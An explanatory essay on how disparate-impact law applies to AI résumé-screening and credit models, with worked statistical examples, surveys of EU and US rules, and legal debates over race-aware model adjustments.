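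The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the program, keep its logs, and tell applicants and workers' representatives that it is using the program. A private employer does not have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, explains that this duty applies to public authorities and to uses such as judging creditworthiness or pricing insurance.

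Anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the rules, including a job applicant, can complain to a national market surveillance authority (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*). Under *Article 99*, developers and employers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. The EU postponed the rules for hiring tools to 2 December 2027 through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

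### What product rules borrow from disparate impact

None of the three laws sets a maximum gap in results between groups. They mostly require companies to investigate, record and disclose, while older discrimination law determines which unequal results are unlawful. Product rules are therefore less of an alternative to disparate-impact liability than they first appear.

Other American proposals lean on the same idea. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveys 75 bills that state and federal legislators introduced between January 2022 and September 2024, and sorts their provisions into four methods:

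- **Banning a use.** A Colorado bill would have stopped landlords from setting rents with algorithms.
- **Regulating the process.** A Louisiana bill would have barred health care providers from basing decisions about patients solely on AI. Other bills require companies to disclose their use of AI or to hear appeals.
- **Regulating inputs.** An Illinois bill originally barred employers from using AI to consider an applicant's race, or a postcode as a substitute for it.
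- **Regulating outputs.** A New Jersey bill would have required employers to calculate selection rates and impact ratios, much as New York City does.

Many bills use more than one method. Of the 44 that expressly address bias, about 82% regulate outputs, or 94% excluding bills that mainly set up commissions. Only two of the 75 bills restrict inputs, and Illinois replaced its input rule with an output rule before passing the bill. Legislators had good reason to avoid input rules. A model without race data can still use proxies for race, and an employer could then cite the missing data as proof that the model had not discriminated.

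The Harvard chapter treats output rules as the counterpart of disparate impact, since both begin with results rather than intent. But a rule that only requires an employer to measure a gap includes only the first of the three steps in a disparate-impact case. Colorado's reference to "unlawful" impact appears to add the other two, business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives. Another New Jersey bill went further than existing law. It would have banned lenders, insurers and health care providers from using systems that selected members of a protected group at a disproportionate rate. As the chapter describes the bill, that rate alone would have made a system discriminatory.

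The chapter concludes from these numbers that legislators are dissatisfied with a law that cannot correct unequal results from neutral systems. The survey is decent evidence of what sponsors wanted, but it includes many bills that failed, and it cannot show whether output rules work. Switching to product rules will not satisfy people who object to disparate impact on principle. An auditor still has to count applicants by race, and a company that adjusts its software in response invites the objection that New Haven faced in *Ricci*. Alston & Bird reports that the Justice Department sought to challenge Colorado's act on equal protection grounds in 2026.

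Product rules also treat software more strictly than people, which is hard to justify. One New Jersey proposal would let workers contest a decision made with an automated tool and demand specific reasons for it. Workers whose manager dismissed them without using software would usually have neither right. An employer could avoid the rule by having recruiters work without software again, though they may be just as biased and nobody audits them.

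The Harvard chapter's preferred response is to hold human decisions to the same standard by keeping and strengthening disparate-impact law for everyone. A narrower defence is that software is easier to test. An auditor can run 2,000 résumés through a program, get a pass rate for each group, and repeat the test after the developer makes a change, which nobody can do with a recruiter. This supports a duty to test, but it does not explain why only people rejected by software should receive reasons.

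### A federal hybrid

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024, would combine product rules with liability. It would prohibit developers and deployers from offering or using algorithms that have an unjustified disparate impact in consequential decisions. It would require independent evaluations before deployment and regular assessments afterwards. The FTC, the states and individuals could enforce it.

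Under this bill, an independent auditor would examine our résumé program before the employer used it, and rejected applicants could still sue if it produced an unjustified disparity. Congress has not passed the bill, which is close to the statute that Bains asked it to enact and would fill many of the gaps in existing law, including in health care.

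## Does the disparate-impact test work on a predictive model?

Two essays that *Stanford Law Review Online* published in September 2026 give nearly opposite answers. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate-impact law works better on algorithms than on the human decision-makers it was designed for. A hiring manager may judge the same résumé differently depending on the time of day, whereas a model applies the same criteria to everyone. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, expect AI to reinforce inequality in ways the doctrine is "poorly equipped to handle". They worry especially that a model can be accurate and still produce large disparities. The essays mostly concern different steps of the test, with Kim and Eisler most convincing on how to prove a disparity and Banks and colleagues on whether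 it can be justified.

### Is the gap real, and is it large?

The ratio of 0.60 in our résumé example gives the size of the gap but not whether chance could explain it. A common check is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the variation that chance alone would produce if both groups were equally likely to pass:

- Overall pass rate: 480 ÷ 2,000 = 0.24
- Standard error: √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0191
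- z: (0.30 − 0.18) ÷ 0.0191 = 6.3

A z of about 2 corresponds to the 5% significance level. A z of 6.3 would arise by chance less than once in a billion samples, so these applicants could easily show that the gap is real. The four-fifths rule and the z-test give the same result here, but they can disagree in other cases.

| Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant at 5%? |
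|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 6.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.67 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 30,000 of 100,000 | 29,000 of 100,000 | 0.97 | 4.9 | No | Yes |

With only 20 applicants in each group, one more pass for group B would have raised the ratio to 0.83, so a court should be slow to infer anything from the original ratio. With 100,000 in each group, the gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is only one percentage point. Because z grows with the number of applicants, nearly any difference will be statistically significant for a model that screens hundreds of thousands of people, so the size of the gap is more useful to examine than its significance.

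Lenders have dealt with this problem longer than most employers have. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test credit models for discrimination. Lenders generally looked for gaps that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Regulators had not set thresholds for either, so lenders chose their own, and one engineer said there was "no black and white, right or wrong, answer here".

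Employers at least have the four-fifths rule, but they may soon lose it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the White House was reviewing the EEOC's plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines, which contain the rule. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Courts could still use statistical significance tests, which don't depend on the guidelines.

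An employer can also change the ratio by moving the cut-off, without changing the model. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and group B's average is 0.39 standard deviations lower. One cut-off gives the pass rates in our example, but others give very different ratios.

| Cut-off | Group A passing | Group B passing | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 4.7% | 0.47 | 4.5 |
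| As in our example | 30% | 18% | 0.60 | 6.3 |
| Lenient | 60% | 44.5% | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Very lenient | 80% | 67.4% | 0.84 | 6.4 |

The most lenient cut-off satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though the program ranks everyone as before. Comparing rejection rates instead of pass rates reverses the trend, since group B's rejection rate is 1.06 times group A's at the strictest cut-off and 1.63 times at the most lenient. The applicants' expert would therefore want everyone's scores as well as the pass rates at the cut-off the employer chose.

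### Which applicants and which practice?

The choice of applicants to compare can matter even more than the choice of test. Suppose our employer was filling two jobs, and the program passed half of each group's warehouse applicants and a tenth of each group's office applicants. If 500 people from group A applied for each job, 300 would pass. If 200 people from group B applied for the warehouse and 800 for the office, 180 would pass. These are the totals in our example, but comparing applicants within each job would show no difference in pass rates between the groups.

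Limiting the comparison to qualified applicants can have a similar effect. Suppose the job requires a licence, which 800 applicants from group A and 500 from group B hold, including everyone who passed. The pass rates become 37.5% and 36%, and the gap nearly disappears. The applicants would then have to challenge the licence requirement itself.

Kim and Eisler argue that the practice is easier to identify with a model than with a group of managers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because individual managers had used their own discretion, and the women couldn't identify a common way in which the managers had used it. An employer that screens résumés with a program applies a single process to everyone. Language models are somewhat random, so they may score the same résumé differently on different runs. But Kim and Eisler cite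 a study of about 361,000 résumés in which leading models showed consistent disparities by race and sex over repeated runs.

Applicants rarely have a model's results, however, and Kim and Eisler blame this for the shortage of successful cases. Identifying the practice to challenge can also be difficult, because applicants may have to choose between the score, the cut-off and the recruiter's use of both. If a developer retrains its model every month, they could also have several versions to test.

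A model may also disadvantage people whom no statute protects. Banks and colleagues expect AI to sort people into groups that nobody specified in advance, using details as trivial as a preferred web browser. Some of these groups will closely match a racial group, so a test by race would reveal the disparity, but members of the others will have no claim because the law protects only a fixed list of traits.

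### When does a prediction justify the gap?

The employer's natural defence is that the score predicts who will do well. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, warns that almost any model that works will pass if courts accept this correlation as business necessity, because developers train a model to correlate with its target, the outcome they want it to predict. That includes models whose target or training data reflect past discrimination. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, quotes Barocas and Selbst's view that courts tend to accept common practices "for which an employer has a plausible story".

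*The Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, by Polek and Sandy, summarises several ways that Barocas and Selbst identified for bias to enter a model. A developer can choose a poor target, label examples unfairly, collect unrepresentative data, leave out useful features or include proxies for a protected trait.

A biased target is especially hard to detect because the usual measures of accuracy compare the model's predictions with that same target. Suppose an employer had 100 workers from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each were good at the job. Managers gave high ratings to all 50 good workers in group A but to only 30 of those in group B. A model that predicted these ratings perfectly would select 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.60. If the employer validated the model against the same ratings, it would find no errors,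 even though the model had failed to select 20 good workers from group B.

A court therefore needs to ask what the employer checked the score against. A court that asked only how well Optum's hospital algorithm predicted costs, and not illness, might have approved it. An employer could check a résumé score against work samples or error rates, though a biased manager can influence those too.

Employers also never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and lenders see repayments only from people they lent to. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that this "selective labels" problem makes it hard to measure a model's accuracy once a company is using it. If a model wrongly rejects good applicants from group B, the employer's own records will contain little evidence of the mistake.

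At least one lender relies on the kind of reasoning that worried Barocas and Selbst. A participant in a study by Black and colleagues said their institution compares a model's predictions for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the legal risk low if the model doesn't make the historical differences worse. A default is better evidence than a manager's opinion, but high interest rates can themselves cause defaults, so past default rates may partly reflect how lenders treated each group. Matching those rates also doesn't show that the lender needs this particular model.

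Kim and Eisler think models make an employer's defence harder. A manager can appeal vaguely to "holistic judgment", but an employer with a model must defend particular features and weights, and it will struggle if its engineers can't explain them. Their argument is convincing if courts insist on an explanation, but if courts accept a correlation, the employer can win without explaining the model. The Office of Legal Counsel's lenient reading of business necessity would make that even easier. Title VII requires the employer to prove that a practice is job-related, which favours closer scrutiny, but it doesn't specify what the employer must compare a score with.

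### When the groups differ

The employer has a better argument if the groups actually differ in the outcome it wants to predict. Suppose that, because of unequal schooling, 400 of the 1,000 applicants from group A would do the job well, compared with 240 of the 1,000 from group B. These shares, 40% and 24%, are the groups' base rates. Our program might then work as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
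|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| Passing applicants who are suitable | 240 of 300 (80%) | 144 of 180 (80%) |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 240 of 400 (60%) | 144 of 240 (60%) |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 60 of 600 (10%) | 36 of 760 (4.7%) |

Applicants who pass are equally likely to be suitable in both groups, and suitable applicants have the same chance of passing. But the overall pass rates differ, and an unsuitable applicant from group A is about twice as likely to pass as one from group B.

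Retraining cannot make all of these rates equal. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of its suitable applicants who pass and *f* the share of its unsuitable applicants who pass. The share of passing applicants who are suitable is *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *t* is 0.60 and *f* is 0.10 in both groups, that share is 80% in group A but only 65% in group B. When base rates differ, a useful model can equalise all three rates only if it never passes an unsuitable applicant. For the same reason, equal error rates generally conflict with calibration, which requires applicants with the same score to be equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group.

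The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. As *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was about equally accurate for both groups. Recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, so COMPAS couldn't satisfy both standards.

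In hiring, disparate-impact law mostly avoids choosing among fairness measures by comparing selection rates and letting employers cite a difference in suitability to justify a gap. *Algorithmic fairness* argues that selection rates would be a poor standard in medicine. If one group is more prone to a dangerous disease, a diagnostic tool that flags both groups equally often will be less accurate and may endanger patients. The article also criticises AI bills that require fairness without defining it, since a developer could pick whichever measure its product satisfies.

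Banks and colleagues are right that the doctrine gives courts little help in weighing one disparity against another. They also point out that accuracy and fairness may increasingly conflict. Removing an arbitrary barrier such as Duke Power's diploma requirement often improved both, but a modern model may gain accuracy by detecting inequalities associated with race. Even so, a court should check whether an apparent difference in base rates is real. In the biased-managers example, the employer's records would show 50 good workers in group A and 30 in group B, although the groups had performed equally well.

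### Finding a less discriminatory algorithm

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that equally accurate models can differ in how unequal their effects are, because they can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. A developer's small choices, such as which records to use for training or how to fill in missing data, can change which applicants a model favours.

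Suppose the developer of our program tries two other versions. One is the same model retrained on a different sample of past employees, and the other ignores gaps in employment. Each passes 480 applicants in total.

| Model | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | Suitable people among those who pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 384 | 82.4% |
| Retrained | 265 | 215 | 0.81 | 384 | 82.4% |
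| Ignores employment gaps | 246 | 234 | 0.95 | 370 | 81.0% |

The retrained model finds just as many suitable people and satisfies the four-fifths rule, so it looks like the alternative that Title VII describes. Ignoring employment gaps almost eliminates the disparity, but 14 fewer suitable people reach the recruiter, so the employer could argue that this version no longer meets its needs.

The retrained model isn't better by every measure, though. Suppose 216 of the suitable applicants it passes come from group A and 168 from group B. It would then pass 54% of group A's suitable applicants and 70% of group B's, whereas the current model passes 60% of each. Accuracy for group A alone would fall from 78.0% to 76.7%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires a less discriminatory alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups, so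 the retrained model would not qualify. The paper's statistical test starts by assuming that no such alternative exists, so an applicant with little data would tend to lose even if there was one.

A developer can search for an alternative by setting a minimum accuracy, training many candidate models and measuring each one's disparity on data not used for training. It then picks the model with the smallest disparity among those that meet the minimum, if the law allows it to choose on that basis. Black and colleagues argue that this adds little work because developers already compare many versions to find the most accurate.

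Upstart uses machine learning to underwrite loans. An independent monitor searched for alternatives to the company's model and found that developers could reduce its disparate impact while keeping comparable performance. The monitor didn't need to explore every stage of development to find these alternatives. This is valuable evidence from a commercial lender, but it comes from one company, and people could disagree about what counts as "comparable" performance.

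Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search on two public datasets. For each modeling method, they trained 10,000 versions of a model, drew up to 100 at random and chose the one with the smallest disparity on evaluation data. They then measured its performance on separate test data and repeated the search 2,000 times. On a dataset of adult incomes, the search reduced the gap in selection rates by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate. The chosen models also made slightly better predictions when the method was random forests, which combine many decision trees, but worse ones when it was logistic regression, a simpler method. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the disparity was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

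These gains are modest compared with the 12-point gap in our example. But retraining the same kind of model covers only a small part of what a developer could change. Changing what the model predicts, as the researchers did with Optum's algorithm, can reduce disparities much more.

### Could a better alternative exist?

Laufer and colleagues show why employers usually have a weak defence if they argue that differing base rates make the disparity unavoidable. In our example, a perfect model would pass the 400 suitable applicants from group A and the 240 from group B. If it also passed 160 unsuitable applicants from group B, it would close the gap and make 160 mistakes. The current program makes 352 mistakes, so a rule with no gap and fewer mistakes is mathematically possible. The paper acknowledges that such a rule might be impossible to find using only what is in a résumé, but the difference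 in base rates doesn't by itself prove that the disparity was necessary.

An employer also cannot easily argue that the search for a less discriminatory model is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but that a developer with full information about the population could efficiently get close. They report that Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) used mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method, to find alternatives for simple linear models. The method works on a fixed dataset and limits both the share of unsuitable people who pass and the share of suitable people who fail.

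Applicants can also exaggerate how well an alternative model would work. Once the employer has made its decisions, an expert can almost always build a model that beats the original on past data, if necessary by memorising the right answers, but that model could be useless for next year's applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that an alternative should count only if a court can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on new applicants and to have a significantly smaller disparity. Judges would have to decide this without new data, so they would need to consider how complicated each model is and how its creator built it.

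The same uncertainty affects the EEOC's 2023 warning about fairer algorithms that a developer considered but did not adopt. In the searches on adult incomes, the random forest with the smallest disparity in evaluation also had the smallest disparity among the candidates on test data only 30–37% of the time. A developer acting in good faith will therefore often reject a version that later proves fairer. Courts should judge the decision by what the developer could have known at the time, although the later results may be a good reason to change models.

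### How far must an employer go?

Under Title VII, applicants must show that an alternative exists, which is difficult without the employer's data. Black and colleagues would require companies to make a reasonable search for alternatives before using a model that has a disparate impact. They argue that a model can hardly be "necessary" if its developer could have found an equally accurate but fairer one with reasonable effort. Soon after *Griggs*, some appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. The 1978 guidelines also made a search for alternatives part of validating a test.

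The argument makes practical sense, but Title VII is an obstacle because it treats alternatives as a separate step after business necessity. Courts could still consider alternatives when deciding what is necessary, but the statute does not clearly require a search for them, and the guidelines that support one may soon be gone.

It is also unclear how much cost a company must accept to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts HUD's 2020 statement that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs" with its 2023 statement that an alternative would not fail just because it involved "some amount of increased cost". Case law similarly suggests that companies need not accept large costs but cannot reject an alternative just because it has some cost.

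Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when a developer can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The developer compares the cost of training another model with the value it places on reducing the disparity. If another model costs $10 and the developer values each percentage point of reduction at $10,000, it can stop once it expects the next model to reduce the disparity by less than 0.001 percentage points. Their method calculates an upper limit on that expected reduction, so the developer can show a court why it stopped.

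In experiments by Hays and colleagues on income, employment and mortgage data, disparity often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one brought a gain of only hundredths of a percent. They estimated that computing time for all the roughly four million models would cost about $165. Commercial models would cost more, and the researchers expect them to vary less because companies train them on much larger datasets. Still, these results weaken the objection that a search for a less discriminatory model could go on for ever.

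Lenders' actual searches are often much narrower. Most of the participants who described their methods to Black and colleagues removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. A few lenders produced thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the original. Lenders searched mainly because of pressure from bank examiners, who can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints, so employers have less reason to search.

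When a search did find a fairer model, executives could decide that it wasn't worth the cost. Some modelling teams would accept almost no loss of performance. One participant said colleagues would treat a difference of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score as meaningful. But another said lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. Courts could use that as a benchmark, since a company that routinely tolerates a 2.5% decline would struggle to argue that a smaller decline makes a fairer model unworkable.

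## Does the liability push companies to decide by race?

To find a less discriminatory algorithm, a developer has to count applicants by race and then prefer one model partly because of that count. Critics of disparate-impact liability object to this, arguing that a company afraid of liability for unequal results will adjust the results by race. They say this is itself disparate treatment, so the law would encourage the conduct that Title VII was written to stop.

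The claim is about incentives, because Title VII does not require equal results and expressly does not require racial balancing. Our employer, whose program passes 30% of group A and 18% of group B, could keep the program by proving that the score is job-related. But that proof is expensive and might not persuade a judge. Making the pass rates more equal may be much cheaper, especially in software, where changing one setting can be enough. Whether this counts as deciding by race depends on what the developer changes and when.

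### What New Haven got wrong

The leading case on the problem is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city rarely held these exams and had paid a consultant $100,000 to develop them. Many candidates studied for months. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 to buy the study materials and have a neighbour read them onto tape.

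| Exam | White pass rate | Black pass rate | Hispanic pass rate | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 64% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Lieutenant | 58.1% | 31.6% | 20% | 0.34 |

All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, others if it didn't. The city discarded the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

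New Haven argued that it had acted in good faith to avoid a disparate-impact lawsuit. By five votes to four, the Court held that good faith was not enough. If employers could discard a test at the slightest sign of a gap, the majority warned, the result would be "a de facto quota system". But it refused to make employers wait until they were certain that a test was unlawful, since few would then correct anything voluntarily. Instead, it required an employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact before taking a race-based action to avoid that liability.

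The pass-rate ratios on New Haven's exams were far below four-fifths, but showing a gap is only the first step of a disparate-impact case. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had turned down an equally valid alternative, and it had no such evidence for either. The consultant had interviewed officers and ridden along with them to learn what the jobs involved, and the city never asked for the technical report that would have described the exams' validity. Nobody had shown that giving the oral exam more weight would select officers equally well.

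Our employer could be in a stronger position than New Haven, because the retrained model described earlier has a much smaller gap than the current one and the same overall accuracy. A careful test of that model would provide the kind of evidence New Haven lacked. *Ricci* therefore gives employers a reason to investigate their software rather than react to the pass rates alone, which answers part of the critics' complaint. Employers still risk being sued from both sides, because they have to act before they know how a judge will assess their evidence.

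The Court also left employers considerable freedom in designing a test. Before anyone takes it, they may consider how to give people of all races a fair opportunity. New Haven's consultant had deliberately surveyed extra minority firefighters while developing the exams, and the majority cited this as one of their merits.

In all of this, the Court was interpreting Title VII. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow a race-based action, even one with a strong basis in evidence. Justice Scalia predicted that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later, and Banks and colleagues think the 2026 voting rights decision in *Callais* has brought it closer.

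### Adjusted scores and college admissions

The 1991 Act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also banned adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race, which rules out the most direct way of avoiding liability. In *Ricci* the Court applied this ban to "banding", which means rounding scores to whole numbers and treating candidates with the same number as tied. Banding would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for the open positions. Rounding is neutral on its face, but the Court said it would have been illegal for the city to adopt it after seeing the results in order to make minority scores look higher.

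The ban may not cover every hiring model. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) suggests that a program analysing work history, rather than answers to set tasks, might not be an "employment test". An employer would be unwise to rely on this, because the general prohibition on disparate treatment would still apply.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a racial classification must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The decision concerned the Constitution and Title VI, so it does not directly govern hiring by private companies, but it makes it harder to argue that a racial preference is acceptable because it helps a disadvantaged group.

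The ruling's reach is disputed. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* proposes a narrow reading, under which a university may not favour or reject particular applicants because of race but may change its criteria for future applicants. The ruling left open whether "top ten percent" plans, which guarantee places to the best students at every high school, are lawful. Such a plan does not classify applicants by race, but a legislature may adopt it to make a university more diverse. Much the same issue arises when a developer removes a feature from a model to narrow a racial gap.

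### Five changes to the résumé program

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat methods for making algorithms fairer as "algorithmic affirmative action", which would put them at serious constitutional risk. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, asks whether an employer may use race to counteract a disparity that a model would otherwise produce. According to Kim, Bent concludes that a race-aware fairness constraint is disparate treatment unless affirmative action law can justify it. Ho, Xiang and Bent are not hostile to these methods, and they look for a defence in affirmative action law, which sets a demanding standard.

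Kim thinks they concede too much. She would first ask whether a change treats anyone worse because of race, and argues that many do not. The table compares her reasoning with a strict colour-blind view like that of the Office of Legal Counsel, which objects even to neutral changes if their purpose is racial.

| Change to the program | On Kim's reasoning | On a strict colour-blind view |
|---|---|---|
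| Measure pass rates by group | Lawful | Probably lawful, but may become evidence of motive |
| Drop a feature that adds little accuracy | Lawful | Depends on why the developer dropped it |
| Choose an equally accurate model with a smaller gap | Lawful for future applicants | Doubtful if the gap was the reason |
| Use race in training but not in decisions | Depends on the method | Probably unlawful if training aims at a racial balance |
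| Set a different cut-off for each group | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |

Few lawyers object to measuring results by race. The Court said in *Ricci* that the size of the gap compelled New Haven to take a hard look at its exams, and an employer that never measures the gap cannot do that. The legal risk comes from what people say about the figures. The Court found that the city had acted because of race, relying on the city's own explanations, which concerned the racial distribution of the results. A plaintiff could use a developer's messages about narrowing a gap in the same way.

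Suppose a hiring program gives points for playing lacrosse at school. The feature helps group A and adds almost nothing to accuracy. Kim would let the developer remove it because of its racial effect, since no applicant is entitled to an irrelevant advantage. She takes the same view of ratings in which supervisors score Black employees below equally productive colleagues. On the stricter view, the removal is legally safe if the developer acted because the feature was useless, but suspect if the aim was to help group B. Real developers will often have both reasons, because the racial gap led them to examine the feature.

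One appeals court has accepted mixed motives of this kind. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white candidate lost a promotion after the city replaced its exam. The court held that he had no claim under *Ricci* even if the city had partly wanted "more racially balanced results". The decision is good authority for changing a test in advance, but it predates the Supreme Court's recent decisions on race.

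Removing a useful feature is harder to defend. The employer in our example lost 14 suitable applicants by ignoring employment gaps. It would want a reason beyond the pass rates, such as evidence that gaps often result from illness and are only weakly related to ability.

An employer can be liable for refusing to use an equally accurate model that produces a smaller racial gap. But Banks and colleagues warn that courts could use *Ricci* to rule against an employer that retrains or replaces a model to narrow such a gap.

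Kim replies that equally accurate models pass different people, so there is no single correct model that a developer departs from by choosing the fairer one. Researchers she cites found that removing even one person's record from the training data can change the outcome for others. A rejected applicant from group A therefore cannot easily prove that race made the difference. The argument is persuasive if the developer compares several candidate models before choosing one. It is weaker if the employer was already using a model, because a court could compare the two directly. In our example, it would see that 35 fewer people from group A pass under the fairer one.

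Timing also affects how disappointed those people can fairly be. Kim thinks *Ricci* has little relevance to most predictive models, because applicants don't spend months studying for a résumé scan. But an applicant who already has an interview invitation has more to lose than one whose résumé is still in the queue. The employer could finish the current round with the old model and use the new one for the next round, although the group B applicants it rejected could still sue over the old model.

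**Using race only in training.** A developer can give the training process each past employee's race, while the finished program sees only a résumé. One method adds a penalty for unequal results, so that training minimises this total:

errors + *w* × gap

Both quantities are percentages, and the developer chooses the weight *w*. Suppose training could produce any of the three models compared earlier.

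| Model | Errors | Gap in pass rates | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 17.6% | 12.0 points | 20.0 | 29.6 |
| Retrained | 17.6% | 5.0 points | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| Ignores employment gaps | 19.0% | 1.2 points | 19.2 | 20.2 |

With a weight of 0.2, training selects the retrained model, which narrows the gap in pass rates without adding errors. With a weight of 1, training selects a model that makes more errors but has almost equal pass rates. Depending on the weight, the same technique can work as a tie-breaker or as something close to a quota.

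Some scholars believe the method is legal if the finished model cannot see race. Kim doubts that this is enough, since a developer could also use race in training to find proxies that exclude a group. She considers automated methods legally uncertain, and most open to challenge when their only aim is proportional results. They are easier to defend when the developer can give a reason for each change, such as unreliable data. She thinks collecting more examples from a group that is scarce in the training data should raise no legal problem.

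A company could set a different cut-off score for each racial group. Suppose scores average 50 in group A and about 46 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Cut-offs of 57 for group A and 53 for group B would pass roughly 24% of each group, but an applicant who scored 55 would pass in group B and fail in group A. Separate cut-offs are the clearest case of what critics fear, and Kim also thinks they are probably illegal.

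The Court once approved an openly racial preference, in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). A company that had historically employed almost no Black craft workers reserved at least half the places in a training programme for Black employees. Only 1.83% of its skilled craft workers were Black, compared with 39% of the local labour force. The plan was temporary and required no white worker to lose a job. Our employer has no comparable history, and the present Court seems unlikely to extend *Weber* to it.

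Kim's most adventurous argument is that using race in a model to make it more accurate need not be disparate treatment. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending less well for Black defendants than for white ones, so a model that ignored race would overstate the risk for some Black defendants. But if the model uses race to correct this, changing only a defendant's race could change the score, which is close to the test for causation the Supreme Court used in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Kim answers that courts should examine the designer's choice, not the model's internal workings. She was writing before the 2023 admissions ruling, and this now looks like the hardest part of her case to win.

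### Quotas nobody can see

Stewart Baker, a lawyer, thinks the danger is greatest where nobody announces a preference. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas*, written just after the White House published its 2022 AI Bill of Rights, he argues that the campaign against algorithmic bias leads "almost inevitably to quotas". Developers often cannot explain a model's predictions, so they cannot separate the fair grounds for a prediction from the unfair ones. They can instead penalise the model for unequal results, or train it on invented data without disparities.

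The developer does this long before an employer buys the product. The employer sees only a program advertised as free of bias, and rejected applicants learn only that a computer turned them down. Baker imagines a university whose model accurately predicts grades and admits many Asian students. After retraining, the model admits fewer Asian students but still chooses the strongest candidates within each group. He calls this "the most scientific of quota systems".

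Baker was attacking the White House document and a privacy bill, not Title VII. In his reading, neither allowed a company to justify a disparity, whereas Title VII does. The bill would also have protected companies that altered results to prevent discrimination or diversify their applicants. Drafters left the provisions he opposed out of the successor bill, as he reported in *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust* on The Volokh Conspiracy.

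He is wrong that quotas are the only remedy. Changing what Optum's hospital algorithm predicted greatly reduced its disparity without any racial target. But his point about vendors does not depend on the bill. If customers want a product with equal pass rates, a vendor has a commercial reason to supply one, and the customers have little reason to ask how the vendor equalized the rates. Applicants from group A would be unable to discover a quota because of the same secrecy that prevents applicants from group B from discovering bias.

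Companies' practices have been mixed. Kim cites a 2020 study of hiring vendors, several of which advertised that they used demographic data when developing a model but not when scoring applicants. It is unclear from the advertisements how much accuracy the vendors gave up or whether they aimed for equal results. Meta's Variance Reduction System is closer to what Baker describes. It adjusts who sees housing adverts partly by estimated race, and the Justice Department negotiated it.

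Lenders, however, have not generally turned to quotas, although bank examiners press them to look for disparate impact. Some of the modelling teams that Black and colleagues studied would accept almost no loss of accuracy to reduce that impact. Employers have less experience of such testing and might react differently. None of these examples shows how often employers equalise results by race.
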